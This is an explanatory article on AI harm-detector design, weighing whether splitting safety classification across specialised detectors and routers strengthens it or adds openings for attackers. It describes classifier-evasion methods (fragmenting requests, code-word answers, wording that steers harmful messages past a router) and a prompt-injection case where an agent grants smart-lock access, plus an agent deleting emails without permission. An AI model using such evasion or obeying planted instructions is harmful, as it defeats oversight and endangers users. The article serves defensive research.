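# Specialised harm detectors and robustness: does splitting a safety decision strengthen it or enlarge the attack surface?

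## How harm detection is divided among components

A harm detector is a model or a rule that judges whether a text, an image or a whole exchange is harmful. Companies that build products on language models run detectors alongside the model because users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get round its training to refuse dangerous requests. Social platforms use much the same technology on their users' posts. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes platforms moving from Perspective API, an older service that scores text for abusive language, to detectors built from language models.

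Harms range from slurs to nerve agents, so engineers have to decide how many components to use to detect them. A general detector covers all harm types with one set of weights (the learned numbers inside a model). A specialised detector covers one harm type or a small group of them, so a system needs several for the same coverage. Researchers disagree about whether dividing detection this way makes a system harder or easier to defeat.

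### What a detector outputs

A detector can act before the language model reads a prompt, while the model computes, or after it has written a response, according to the survey *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). The detector returns "allow" or "block", and if it returns "block", the system replaces the response with a refusal. A jailbreak therefore has to get past both the detector and the model's own training. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) checks a response in batches as the model writes it, so it can stop the response partway through.

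A detector's verdict is usually based on a numeric score. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work at a company that sells detectors, write that commercial services pass a text y when its risk score S(y) is at or below a threshold τ and suppress it otherwise. Many detectors produce one such score per harm type. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide lists 13 categories, each with a score between 0 and 1 and its own flag, plus one overall flag. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and violence is the only category flagged. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic block.

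Other detectors return less detail. Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a safe-or-unsafe flag and a category, while WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, returns yes-or-no answers without a category, as Chance and Chang point out. Someone using WildGuard can't set a stricter threshold for self-harm than for profanity, because its output doesn't distinguish them.

### Five designs and one message

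Unsafe messages often involve more than one kind of harm. For example, a user might say they want to end their life and ask where to buy sleeping pills without a prescription, which involves both self-harm and drugs. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations in which 35% of the unsafe examples have more than one harm label.

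A **general detector with many labels** scores the message on every label in a single pass. OpenAI's detector would presumably give high scores for self-harm intent and for "illicit", its category for advice on illegal acts. It has three self-harm categories and none specifically for drugs. Newer general detectors also handle more than text. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a fairly small Nvidia model that checks prompts, images and responses together in 12 languages.

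With **independent specialised detectors**, a self-harm detector and a drug detector each read the whole message without access to the other's result. An aggregator, the rule or model that turns several outputs into one decision, then combines the results, and the system blocks if either detector fires. Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*, built a library of compact detectors at IBM along these lines, one per harm, many of them small enough to run without a graphics processor. Three of them (explicit hate, implicit hate and stigma) ran side by side in an internal tool with more than 25,000 users. A specialised detector can also guard a single high-stakes area. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs only for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,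 so they would not cover a message about sleeping pills.

A **router with specialised detectors behind it** first examines each message and selects which detectors will check it. If R(x) is the set of detectors that the router selects for message x, and Eᵢ(x) is the set of harms that detector i reports, the system's output is the union of Eᵢ(x) over all i in R(x). Independent detectors are the special case where R(x) always contains every detector. In Mo and colleagues' proposed system, RouteGuard, the same specialised detector covers self-harm and drugs, so one referral would be enough for this message. The router can also select no detectors. This null route saves computation on harmless traffic, but if the router selects it for a harmful message, no specialised detector checks that message. Cunningham and colleagues use a related design that divides the work by the computation required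 instead of by harm type. A lightweight classifier checks all traffic and sends roughly 10% of it to a more computationally intensive one.

**Agents that consult one another** are detectors built on language models that exchange messages. In *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a manager agent reads the content, selects one to three expert agents and writes each a note on what to look for. These experts represent viewpoints on hate speech, such as a sociologist's, rather than types of harm, but the same design can be used with agents that each detect one type of harm. A manager could tell the self-harm agent that the user has also asked about pills, which might change how that agent reads a vague sentence. *Agentic Moderation* (2025) places cooperating agents before and after a model that handles images and text.

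The last design uses **one model that answers a separate question per harm**. Google's detector works this way, as the ShieldGemma Team (2024) explain in *ShieldGemma*. The system shows the model the text together with one policy, such as the policy on hate speech, and the model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the text violates it. The score comes from the probabilities of those two words. With the settings behind the team's published results, the formula reduces to

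score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

so a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2 produces a score of 0.75. The system repeats this for each harm and takes the highest score as its overall result. The example message would probably register under "dangerous content", whose definition includes instructions for suicide. None of the six definitions mentions drugs. This counts as a general detector, since the weights are the same throughout, but the decision is still split into separate runs that something has to combine.

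The attack surface of these systems is the set of components and channels that an attacker can influence to change the decision. An attacker usually controls only the input text or image, but everything that processes that input is part of the surface, including components that only receive another component's output. Routers, aggregators and message channels are coordination points, which exist only because the decision is split.

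| Design | What judges harm | Coordination points |
|---|---|---|
| General detector, many labels | One model, one pass | None |
| Independent specialised detectors | One model per harm type | Aggregator |
| Router with specialised detectors | One model per harm type or group | Router, aggregator |
| Agents | Several language-model agents | Manager, message channels, aggregator |
| One question per harm | One model, one pass per harm | Aggregator |

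### Counting the errors

Imagine a detector that screens 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that get through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that the detector blocks, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Recall is the share of harmful messages caught, which is 100% minus the miss rate, or 80%. Precision is the share of blocked messages that were harmful, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to about 71%.

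Papers use other names for some of these measures. Wang and colleagues call the miss rate on jailbreak attempts the "pass guardrail rate". They distinguish it from the attack success rate, which counts an attempt only if the detector misses it and the language model then produces something harmful. A weak detector in front of a cautious model can therefore result in a high miss rate but a low attack success rate.

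F1 depends on the share of test messages that are harmful. If the same detector, with the same miss rate and false-alarm rate, receives 10,000 messages of which 100 are harmful, it still catches 80 but also blocks 495 harmless ones. Precision drops to about 14% and F1 to about 24%. GuardZoo, unlike real traffic, is split almost evenly between safe and unsafe examples, so a good F1 on such a benchmark is little guide to how many ordinary users a deployed detector would block.

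Detectors that name the harm type can be scored with macro F1 or micro F1. Macro F1 is the plain mean of the F1 scores for each category, while micro F1 pools the counts from all categories first, so large categories dominate. GuardZoo has 2,259 examples labelled only as hate speech or harassment and 70 labelled only as child abuse. A detector that went from perfect to useless on child abuse would lose a fifteenth of its macro F1, since there are 15 categories, but its micro F1 would barely change. Mo and colleagues compute both figures on unsafe examples only, so neither counts false alarms on harmless messages.

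Lowering a detector's threshold makes it miss less harm but block more innocent people. Comparing miss rates is therefore fair only when the false-alarm rates are about equal, which is why Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their main comparison so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which their work builds on, reports that its detectors raised refusals by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and Cunningham and colleagues regard even that increase as an obstacle to deployment.

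### Three things called robustness

Papers on detectors use "robustness" for at least three properties, and a lot of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One measure of a detector is its accuracy on familiar data, which researchers test by training it on part of a collection and testing it on the rest. A good result shows little more than that the detector learned something.

Robustness can also mean accuracy on unfamiliar sources. Mo and colleagues keep two of their nine source datasets out of training and describe better scores on them as improved robustness. Achintalwar and colleagues found that detectors trained on one style of text, such as news headlines or social media posts, made confident mistakes on other styles. Users of their internal tool also ran into many false alarms from the implicit-hate detector. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested safety-tuned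 models on posts from the social network Bluesky. It calls these models "specialized", meaning specialised in safety, not in one harm. One model tuned to a fixed list of harms did worse than its untuned base model on all four sets of posts. All these tests use unfamiliar text, but nobody in them is trying to fool the detector.

The remaining property is resistance to an attacker, who chooses inputs that work. Suppose a detector misses 2% of harmful inputs on a fixed test. An attacker who makes 50 attempts, each with an independent 2% chance of getting through, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than one who only retries, and can then reuse whatever worked.

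A static attacker's inputs were made without the defence in mind, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Kuamr and colleagues test detectors partly on prompts that had already broken the safety training of Claude, GPT and LLaMA models. This is a static attack because the prompts weren't aimed at the detectors. Cunningham and colleagues use static jailbreak data to compare components with few resources, then have people spend over 1,700 hours trying to break their systems. Some tests fall in between. For example, the test set in *Constitutional Classifiers* includes jailbreaks designed to get past classifier-guarded systems, but it is a fixed list and can't adjust to the particular system being tested.

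Only resistance to attackers, especially adaptive ones, can show whether splitting a safety decision enlarges the attack surface. If a router sends 1% of a benchmark's harmful messages down the null route, the score will reflect that 1% loss, but not whether someone who knows about the router can produce such messages at will. Prompts written to break a single chatbot don't test this either, because they weren't designed to target a router. The test has to use an adaptive attacker against the whole system as deployed, with all its detectors and coordination points running together.

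### The positions

Those who favour splitting argue that it improves accuracy, because different harms need different boundaries and one set of weights that has to learn all of them will blur some. Mo and colleagues call this task interference. Their example is an agent that deletes a user's emails without permission, which is plainly unsafe but fits no ordinary definition of harmful content. They also argue that when a new threat appears, developers can train one new detector and update the router without changing the existing detectors.

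Opponents object that each coordination point gives attackers a new target, and that dividing the work can hide harm that is visible only in the whole. Cunningham and colleagues make the second point about a different kind of split, in which one detector checks inputs and another checks outputs. Attackers got past that pair by scattering a request across harmless-looking fragments or by having the model answer in code words, and the team replaced the pair with a single detector that reads the response together with the prompt.

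On another view, the number of detectors matters much less than whether they miss different inputs. Researchers have to measure this, since two detectors with different names may have learned the same blind spots from similar training data. On this view, a second detector that fails wherever the first one fails adds computation but very little protection, while one with different weaknesses can be worth having even if it is mediocre alone. For example, Cunningham and colleagues paired a separate classifier model with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations. They report that the pair did better on static jailbreak data than either part alone.

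## The case for specialised detectors

Supporters of specialised detectors point out that harms differ in what makes them harmful. Hate speech depends on whom a message targets and how, whereas an AI agent can do something unsafe just by acting without permission, such as deleting a user's emails. A detector trained to spot harmful content would find little evidence of harm in that deletion.

Results in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) support the case for specialised detectors. Llama Guard 3, a general detector, caught 85% of a curated set of violations while blocking 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents come across planted instructions while they work, it caught only 54% at nearly the same false-alarm rate (10%). The paper attributes this drop to the detector's training on harmful content, which transfers only partly to the rules agents have to follow.

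Supporters of splitting argue that the obvious remedy, training one detector on both kinds of violation, would cause the task interference that Mo and colleagues describe, also known by the older name negative transfer. Magnossão de Paula, Rosso and Spina (2023), in *Mitigating Negative Transfer with Task Awareness*, explain how it can arise in a model that detects sexism, hate speech and toxic language together. A shared encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, and a separate output layer for each task takes those numbers as input. Features that help with one task may be noise for another. The encoder can also become biased towards whichever task is harder or has more training data. That would matter for rare harms such as child abuse, which has far fewer examples in GuardZoo than hate speech.

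However, Magnossão de Paula and colleagues kept a single model and told it which task it was doing, either by adding a phrase such as "Sexism detection" to the input or by inserting a small block that adjusts the encoder's output for each task. They report that this reduced negative transfer and beat the previous best results on two public benchmarks. So interference can be a real problem, but separate detectors aren't the only way to address it. ShieldGemma gives a single model a similar cue by asking it a separate question for each harm.

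One argument for a split system is that it is easier to extend, because a general detector is hard to update. Retraining the general detector on every threat whenever a new one appears takes a lot of compute, and the developers have to check that it still handles the old ones. Training it only on the new threat takes less compute but can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the new training overwrites what the model learned before.

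### GuardZoo and RouteGuard

Mo and colleagues make all of these arguments, and their system, RouteGuard, is the most direct test of them. They needed a benchmark that covered many harms under one set of definitions, so they built GuardZoo from samples in nine existing datasets, ranging from chatbot conversations to records of agents using tools. They reduced the datasets' differing labels to 15 harm categories and relabelled all 32,460 samples. Three language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, first labelled each sample independently. If all three agreed on both the verdict and the exact categories, the team kept their label, which settled 20,133 samples. Human annotators decided the other 12,327. Mo and colleagues call GuardZoo human-annotated, but about 62% of its labels come from language models, and the benchmark includes any mistake that all three models made on the same sample.

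Because 35% of the unsafe samples have several labels, a system that sent each message to only one specialised detector could miss some of them. To avoid this, RouteGuard's router can select several detectors.

RouteGuard groups the categories into five domains, with one specialised detector for each.

| Domain | Harm categories |
|---|---|
| Agent safety | Agent safety |
| Cybersecurity | Cyberattack; copyright violations; sensitive information of organisations and governments |
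| Physical harm | Physical harm, weapons and drugs; self-harm; mental health crisis; animal abuse; child abuse |
| Non-violent misconduct | Non-violent unethical behaviour |
| Social risks | Hate speech, discrimination and harassment; controversial topics and politics; misinformation on ethics, laws and safety; sexually explicit content |

This adds up to 14 categories, because the paper's list doesn't assign terrorism and organised crime to any domain. That may just be a mistake in an appendix. But if the list is accurate, no specialised detector covers terrorism, and the router learned to treat the benchmark's 154 terrorism-only samples as harmless.

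Each specialised detector started as a copy of Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a small open detector with 0.6 billion parameters, and Mo and colleagues then trained each copy on its own domain. Let V* be the set of categories that truly apply to a message, and Dᵢ the set of categories in detector i's domain. The detector learns to output

V* ∩ Dᵢ,

which means the true categories that belong to its domain, or the word "none" if there aren't any. The cybersecurity detector should therefore output "none" for a harmless recipe and also for a racist insult. Mo and colleagues train the detectors to ignore each other's harms so that they don't all fire on anything unpleasant. This also gives each detector a simpler job. A general detector has to choose among 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of categories, while the cybersecurity detector, with three categories, chooses among eight.

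The router is another Qwen3Guard model, which reads the message and writes out a list of domains. Its training target is every domain with at least one true category,

R*(x) = {i : V* ∩ Dᵢ ≠ ∅}.

RouteGuard's router selects a list of detectors for each message. For a harmless message, this list is empty, which is called the null route. RouteGuard runs the selected detectors and takes the union of their outputs. It treats a message as safe if the router selects nothing or if every selected detector outputs "none".

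In one GuardZoo sample, a user asks an agent to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction, and the agent obeys it by giving someone else permanent access to the user's smart lock. The correct labels are agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. A perfect router would select three detectors, one for each label. If the router missed the cybersecurity domain, RouteGuard would omit one label but still flag the conversation.

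This design should reduce false alarms but increase misses. RouteGuard blocks a harmless message only if the router refers it and a detector flags it. A harmful message gets through if either stage misses it. For example, if the router referred 95% of harmful messages to the right detectors, and those detectors caught 95% of what they received, the system would catch only about 90%.

### RouteGuard's results

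Mo and colleagues trained RouteGuard and several general detectors on 80% of the data from seven sources, then tested them on the remaining 20% and on two sources held out of training, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset. In the table, "unsafe F1" scores only the safe-or-unsafe decision, and the size after RouteGuard's name is that of its router.

| | Familiar sources: unsafe F1 | Macro F1 | Micro F1 | Held-out sources: unsafe F1 | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
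|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard-8B | 91.48 | 70.99 | 72.21 | 66.33 | 30.37 | 53.00 |
| RouteGuard-4B | 91.45 | 70.24 | 71.88 | 66.05 | 31.01 | 53.08 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.26 | 70.54 | 71.84 | 36.94 | 19.23 | 23.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.46 | 68.80 | 70.35 | 66.11 | 28.93 | 46.38 |

On familiar sources, RouteGuard-8B beats the best general detector by only 0.45 points of macro F1 (70.99 against 70.54). Macro F1 is a mean over 15 categories, so a change of 7 points in one category could produce that gap. In a category as rare as child abuse, a few test samples could change the score by that much, and the paper gives no error bars. RouteGuard-8B is also larger than the general detector, because it adds five small detectors to an 8-billion-parameter router.

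Training a general detector on GuardZoo's categories made far more difference than splitting did. It raised Qwen3Guard-8B's macro F1 from 26.63 to 70.54, although the starting score was bound to be low because the untrained model used different categories.

The case for splitting looks better on the held-out sources. RouteGuard-4B has a micro F1 of 53.08, against 46.38 for Llama Guard 3, the strongest general detector there. On the safe-or-unsafe decision, however, the best scores are nearly equal, at 66.33 for RouteGuard-8B and 66.11 for Llama Guard 3. RouteGuard's clear advantage was therefore in identifying the type of harm, with little improvement in detecting unsafe content. That is useful to a service that shows a crisis line for self-harm and suspends accounts for cyberattacks, but not to one that blocks everything unsafe in the same way.

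Despite the near-tie, the two detectors also differed in the kinds of error they made. RouteGuard-8B's accuracy on the held-out sources was 87.09%, against 84.77% for Llama Guard 3. If accuracy and F1 both cover all 6,663 held-out samples, the scores imply that RouteGuard missed about 140 more harmful samples and raised about 300 fewer false alarms, so its higher accuracy came from blocking less. This pattern is expected when two stages have to agree before anything is blocked. A different threshold might reverse it, so missing fewer harmful samples here doesn't make Llama Guard 3 the better detector.

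Qwen3Guard-8B did much worse on the held-out sources, with an unsafe F1 of 36.94. This comparison favours RouteGuard most, and RouteGuard consists entirely of Qwen3Guard models. But interference is a poor explanation for the low score, because Llama Guard 3 also uses one set of weights for every harm and had the same training data, and it held up about as well as RouteGuard.

Performance depends heavily on the router. Mo and colleagues also tried four simpler routers with the same five specialised detectors, and macro F1 on familiar sources fell to between 48.55 and 58.96. One general detector would have done better than five excellent specialised detectors with a mediocre router. The experiments also did not test the system against anyone trying to defeat it.

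### Does interference explain the gains?

Mo and colleagues also compared specialised and general detectors of the same size within each domain, using macro F1 over that domain's categories only.

| Detector | Agent | Cyber | Social | Non-violent | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised, 0.6B | 94.37 | 83.68 | 70.66 | 81.53 | 78.63 |
| Specialised, 4B | 94.86 | 83.33 | 70.66 | 81.75 | 80.77 |
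| Specialised, 8B | 93.62 | 83.66 | 71.82 | 83.31 | 80.29 |
| General, 0.6B | 80.64 | 80.62 | 68.94 | 82.58 | 73.12 |
| General, 4B | 81.58 | 81.39 | 73.45 | 82.87 | 78.21 |
| General, 8B | 83.12 | 81.37 | 74.23 | 82.80 | 78.34 |

The paper's best evidence for interference is in the agent column. A specialised detector with 0.6 billion parameters scores 94.37, while a general detector more than ten times its size scores 83.12. If the general detectors only lacked capacity, making them larger should have closed more of that gap. In theory, interference should also be worst in agent safety, because judging an agent's actions is so different from judging what people write.

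The pattern is weaker in other domains. In the social domain, the 4B and 8B general detectors outscore specialised detectors of the same size by 2.8 and 2.4 points. Hate speech, sexual content and political misinformation may have enough in common that learning them alongside other harms helps. For non-violent misconduct, the general detector scores higher at two of the three sizes. The five smallest specialised detectors average about 78.8 when weighted by the number of categories in each domain, compared with 74.7 for the smallest general detector and 78.5 for the largest. These results suggest that specialisation saves compute by letting small models match a large general one, but adds little when both the specialised and general detectors are large.

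Another experiment held the number and size of the detectors constant. Mo and colleagues trained five detectors on all the categories, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. They then trained a router to pick whichever detectors gave the best answer for each message. With a 0.6B router, picking two of these detectors gave a slightly higher macro F1 than RouteGuard. With a 4B router, RouteGuard's score improved while the other system's barely changed, which put RouteGuard ahead. This makes sense because detectors with the same training differ mostly by chance, so even a better router can't learn much about which one to pick. Specialised detectors differ in ways the router can predict from the message. The benefit of specialisation therefore depended on having a capable router.

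Results from outside GuardZoo also suggest that specialised detectors do well on the tasks they were built for but are unreliable on others. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that specialise in a format or a type of rule instead of a harm. PolicyGuard-4B, trained to spot violations of written policies, had an F1 of 87.59 on its own benchmark but 7.05 on ATBench, a set of agent records. AgentDoG-4B, a detector for agent records, had the best F1 on ATBench, 71.10, but scored 60.64 on PolicyGuard's benchmark.

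Pham and colleagues then trained a single 0.6B model on 1,000 safety cases, rewriting each one in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent record. It scored between 64.78 and 74.93 on their three main benchmarks and lost an average of only about a third of a point on ordinary prompts and responses. This suggests that a small general model can learn new formats without much interference, at least with training designed for the purpose. However, the single model didn't match the best specialised detector on any of the three benchmarks. With a router that always picked the right specialised detector, the average would be about 78, compared with about 69 for the single model. Real routers make mistakes, and a detector with an F1 of 7 on the wrong material would do very little to make up for them.

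### Adding a new harm

Mo and colleagues simulated the arrival of new threats by introducing the five domains one at a time, beginning with agent safety and physical harm. They trained the general detectors on each new domain. For RouteGuard, they trained a new specialised detector each time, left the earlier ones unchanged and updated the router with a 20% sample of the data from every domain so far. The general detectors got worse at naming harms as the domains accumulated, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance.

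The comparison wasn't quite fair, though. RouteGuard's router saw a sample of old data at every update, a standard way to prevent forgetting, but Mo and colleagues don't describe doing the same for the general detectors. They acknowledge that their experiment assumes access to this sample. Giving the general detectors the same 20% sample would show how much of RouteGuard's advantage comes from its structure.

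Other researchers have reduced forgetting inside a single detector. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a general detector that recognises unfamiliar jailbreaks and learns from them after deployment. After these updates, the detector kept an F1 of 85% on familiar data, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard under the same procedure. However, it was learning new ways to disguise harmful requests, and a new type of harm could be harder to add.

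A general detector may not need retraining if it can read its categories from the prompt. *ProGuard* (2025) trained a text-and-image model this way, shuffling the category numbers so that the model had to read the descriptions instead of memorising positions. Training sometimes also removed the correct category, so the model had to recognise that the risk was not listed and propose a name for it. An operator can add a harm category to such a detector by writing a paragraph describing it, which is less work than training a new detector and updating a router. But when the harm is subtle, a written description is unlikely to work as well as thousands of labelled examples.

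### Splitting by community

Detectors can specialise by community as well as by type of harm. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on Reddit, which consists of thousands of communities, called subreddits, with their own rules. One version of the system has seven detectors, each trained on the comments that moderators removed from one subreddit, such as r/science or r/politics. The other has five detectors, each trained on one kind of rule-breaking, such as incivility or spam.

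For each comment, the system weights every detector by how relevant it seems. The detectors with the highest weights then vote, either equally or in proportion to their weights. In the weighted vote, a detector with more than half the total weight decides alone. When a trained classifier assigned the weights, one detector decided alone in about 70% of cases.

Goyal and colleagues tested both versions on 30 subreddits that the detectors had never seen. The best community version reached an F1 of 0.72 and the best rule-breaking version 0.67, compared with 0.656 for the strongest single model trained on all seven communities together. But the community detectors varied more. In the versions built on Meta's Llama model, their F1 ranged from 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 on r/Overwatch, a video game forum, while the rule-breaking detectors stayed between 0.58 and 0.69.

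The steadiness of the rule-breaking detectors is less impressive than it looks. The main test had equal numbers of removed and kept comments, so a system that removed every comment would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. In one typical configuration, the rule-breaking detectors had a recall of 80% and a precision of 53%, which means they wrongly flagged about 70% of the kept comments. Goyal and colleagues recommend this version only for sorting comments that a human moderator will then review. The categories may partly explain the weak results, because the researchers grouped the subreddits' rules by hand and put r/anime's ban on explicit content under "bad-faith or unsubstantiated arguments".

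The evidence is stronger for the community version. Goyal and colleagues used more realistic data, in which moderators had removed only 5% of comments, and measured how often a detector ranked a removed comment above a kept one. The best community version did so 90% of the time on r/Overwatch and 71% on r/hillaryclinton, compared with 85% and 66% for the single model. MoMoE therefore mainly supports specialisation by community. Splitting by type of violation, which is closer to what RouteGuard does, gained very little.

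Knowledge of a community may matter even more for implicit hate speech, which relies on stereotypes and allusions instead of slurs. A post expressing nostalgia for the old American South, for instance, means something different to a reader who knows about segregation. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system in which a moderator agent classifies each post as hateful, harmless or unclear. If a post is unclear, the moderator consults a second agent that represents the targeted group. The system creates this agent from Wikipedia articles about the group's history and culture, then combines the two agents' assessments.

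The researchers tested the system on 100 short texts for each of six groups: Black people, Asians, Muslims, Jewish people, women and LGBTQ people. On average, it missed 25% of hateful texts and flagged 3% of harmless ones. The underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed 41% and flagged 4.5% when the researchers only told it to reason step by step. The system's advantage was largest for texts about Jewish people, where it caught 75% of hateful texts, compared with 46% for step-by-step reasoning. For texts about Black people, step-by-step reasoning did slightly better, catching 82% compared with the system's 80%.

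Without consultation, the moderator's recall fell to between 0% and 64%, depending on the group. This drop may overstate the value of consultation, because the moderator seems to flag unusually few texts on its own. It caught none of the hateful texts about LGBTQ people, while the same model with a plain prompt caught 43%. Perhaps the moderator relies on the community agents for hard cases and does badly without them. The comparison with step-by-step reasoning is a better measure of what the system adds.

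Even that gain may not come from splitting the decision. All the agents run on the same Gemini model, so there are no separate weights that could reduce interference. The community agents also have access to Wikipedia articles that the plain prompts didn't include, and a single model with the same articles might do just as well. The moderator receives the name of the targeted group with each post, so it doesn't have to work out which specialist to use, as RouteGuard's router does.

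### Harm in technical language

General detectors are weakest where recognising harm takes professional knowledge. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide large "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding large ones misleads people about how risky the assets are. A detector that can't interpret the term has no basis for flagging the request.

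Choi and colleagues, some of whom work at a South Korean bank, collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law. They had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts based on these terms, and three other language models labelled them. The test set has 2,275 items. Experts checked only the financial items, and their labels agreed closely with the models'.

| Detector | F1 on technical prompts | F1 on technical responses |
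|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Azure | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive version) | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |

The near-zero scores arose partly because older moderation services were designed to detect hate, violence and sexual content, not misleading accounts. The gap between ExpGuard and the other detectors built from language models is more informative. Choi and colleagues emphasise ExpGuard's 15.3-point lead over WildGuard on responses, but the closest rival there, Aegis-Guard, trailed by only 5.5 points. ExpGuard also had an advantage because its technical training data came from the same process as the test data.

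ExpGuard is a general detector by the definitions used here, though it often serves as a natural example of the benefits of specialisation. A single model with 7 billion parameters covers finance, medicine, law and ordinary harms, and roughly two thirds of its training data is unrelated to the three professions. When Choi and colleagues removed the technical data, its F1 on technical prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3. Including that data also slightly raised the average F1 on public benchmarks of ordinary harms, from 85.1 to 85.7 for prompts and from 77.9 to 78.5 for responses. If different harms interfered with each other, these scores should have fallen. A bank that wants its detector to understand financial terms such as "haircut" could therefore start by adding financial examples to the training data of its existing general detector.

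## The case that added components give attackers more openings

Critics of splitting argue that a failure in a router, manager or aggregator can cancel the work of a good specialised detector. Such a failure lets harm through if the component can remove a check, but does little damage if it can only add one.

### When the router is wrong

A harmful message on the null route goes unchecked, and one sent to the wrong detector can also get through. Mo and colleagues trained each of RouteGuard's detectors to ignore the harms that the others cover. If the router sends a request for malware only to the social-risks detector, the correct output under that training is "none", and the request gets through.

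Suppose the router fails to send a share mᵣ of harmful messages to the right detector, and that detector misses a share mₑ of the harmful messages that reach it. The system catches a message only if both stages work, which happens with probability (1 − mᵣ)(1 − mₑ). The miss rate of the router and detector together is therefore

1 − (1 − mᵣ)(1 − mₑ) = mᵣ + mₑ − mᵣmₑ.

If an attack is blocked only when a detector and an added component both catch it, and each independently misses 5% of attacks, the combined miss rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%, almost twice that of the detector alone.

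The same arithmetic reduces false alarms on harmless messages. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on using language models to test computer systems for weaknesses, notes that the false-alarm rates of two stages in series multiply if their errors are independent. Two stages that each flag 5% of harmless messages would together block only 0.25%. But the paper warns that stages built from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs. If two stages made exactly the same mistakes, the second would change nothing, and the miss and false-alarm rates would both be 5%. RouteGuard's router and detectors all started as Qwen3Guard models, so using two stages probably adds fewer misses and prevents fewer false alarms than the formulas suggest.

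These calculations assume that nobody is trying to cause the errors. An attacker only has to beat one of the two stages and can concentrate on the weaker one. If they find wording that sends half of their harmful messages down the null route, the system misses at least half of them, even if every detector behind the router is perfect.

RouteGuard's router is also an attractive target because it does more than choose a specialised detector. Its null route means "safe", so it has to separate safe from unsafe across all harm types at once, which in effect makes it a general detector placed in front of the specialised ones.

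### Attacks on other kinds of router

There are no tests of RouteGuard under attack, so the closest evidence comes from routers that choose which language model answers a question. Their purpose is usually to save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model.

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested routers that send each request to either a stronger or a weaker model. They used 50 harmful requests in a plain form and two disguised forms. Two open routers sent only 4% and 8% to the stronger model, GPT-4o. The rest went to Mistral-7B, a small model that complied with every harmful request in the test. GPT-4o refused every request in the plain form and in one disguised form, but complied with 60% in the other. A third open router sent 48% to GPT-4o, about the same as choosing at random.

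Kassem and colleagues found that the routers relied on broad categories, sending almost all maths and coding questions to the stronger model, even very easy ones. Harmful requests apparently didn't resemble the questions that the routers had learned to treat as difficult. Nobody had designed these requests to fool a router, so the finding shows that a router can undermine safety without being attacked. However, these routers were trained to predict answer quality, and a router trained to recognise harm might not do as badly.

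In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who target the router by adding text to a query to change which model receives it. Some want to run up the operator's costs or make the answers worse. Others want a harmful question to reach a less safe model. On 250 harmful prompts, the stronger model in the study failed about 10% of the time, compared with 76% for the weaker one. The researchers found that existing routers were vulnerable, especially to attacks that run up costs, and that one router failed every time on nearly all benchmarks.

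This result is less alarming for harm detection than it sounds. An attacker runs up costs by making an easy question look difficult. The equivalent attack on a safety router makes a harmless message look as if it needs checking, which wastes computation but lets nothing harmful through. To reach the null route, an attacker has to make a harmful message look harmless, and the study's most striking results don't cover that kind of attack.

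Zhang and colleagues propose a filter that compares each query with known normal ones before the router sees it. It detected over 99% of existing attacks with an average false-alarm rate below 2.5%, but only in a static test. A rate near 2.5% would be high for a component that only protects the router, since Cunningham and colleagues saw a 0.38% rise in refusals as an obstacle to deployment. An operator could reduce the harm from false alarms by sending suspicious queries to every detector instead of blocking them.

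A router built on a language model may also follow instructions that a user writes into a message. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns about giving untrusted text to a router that can relax its own rules. A safety router has to read untrusted text, so its designers can't keep that text away from it. They can instead limit the router's powers, for example by always running certain detectors whatever the router selects.

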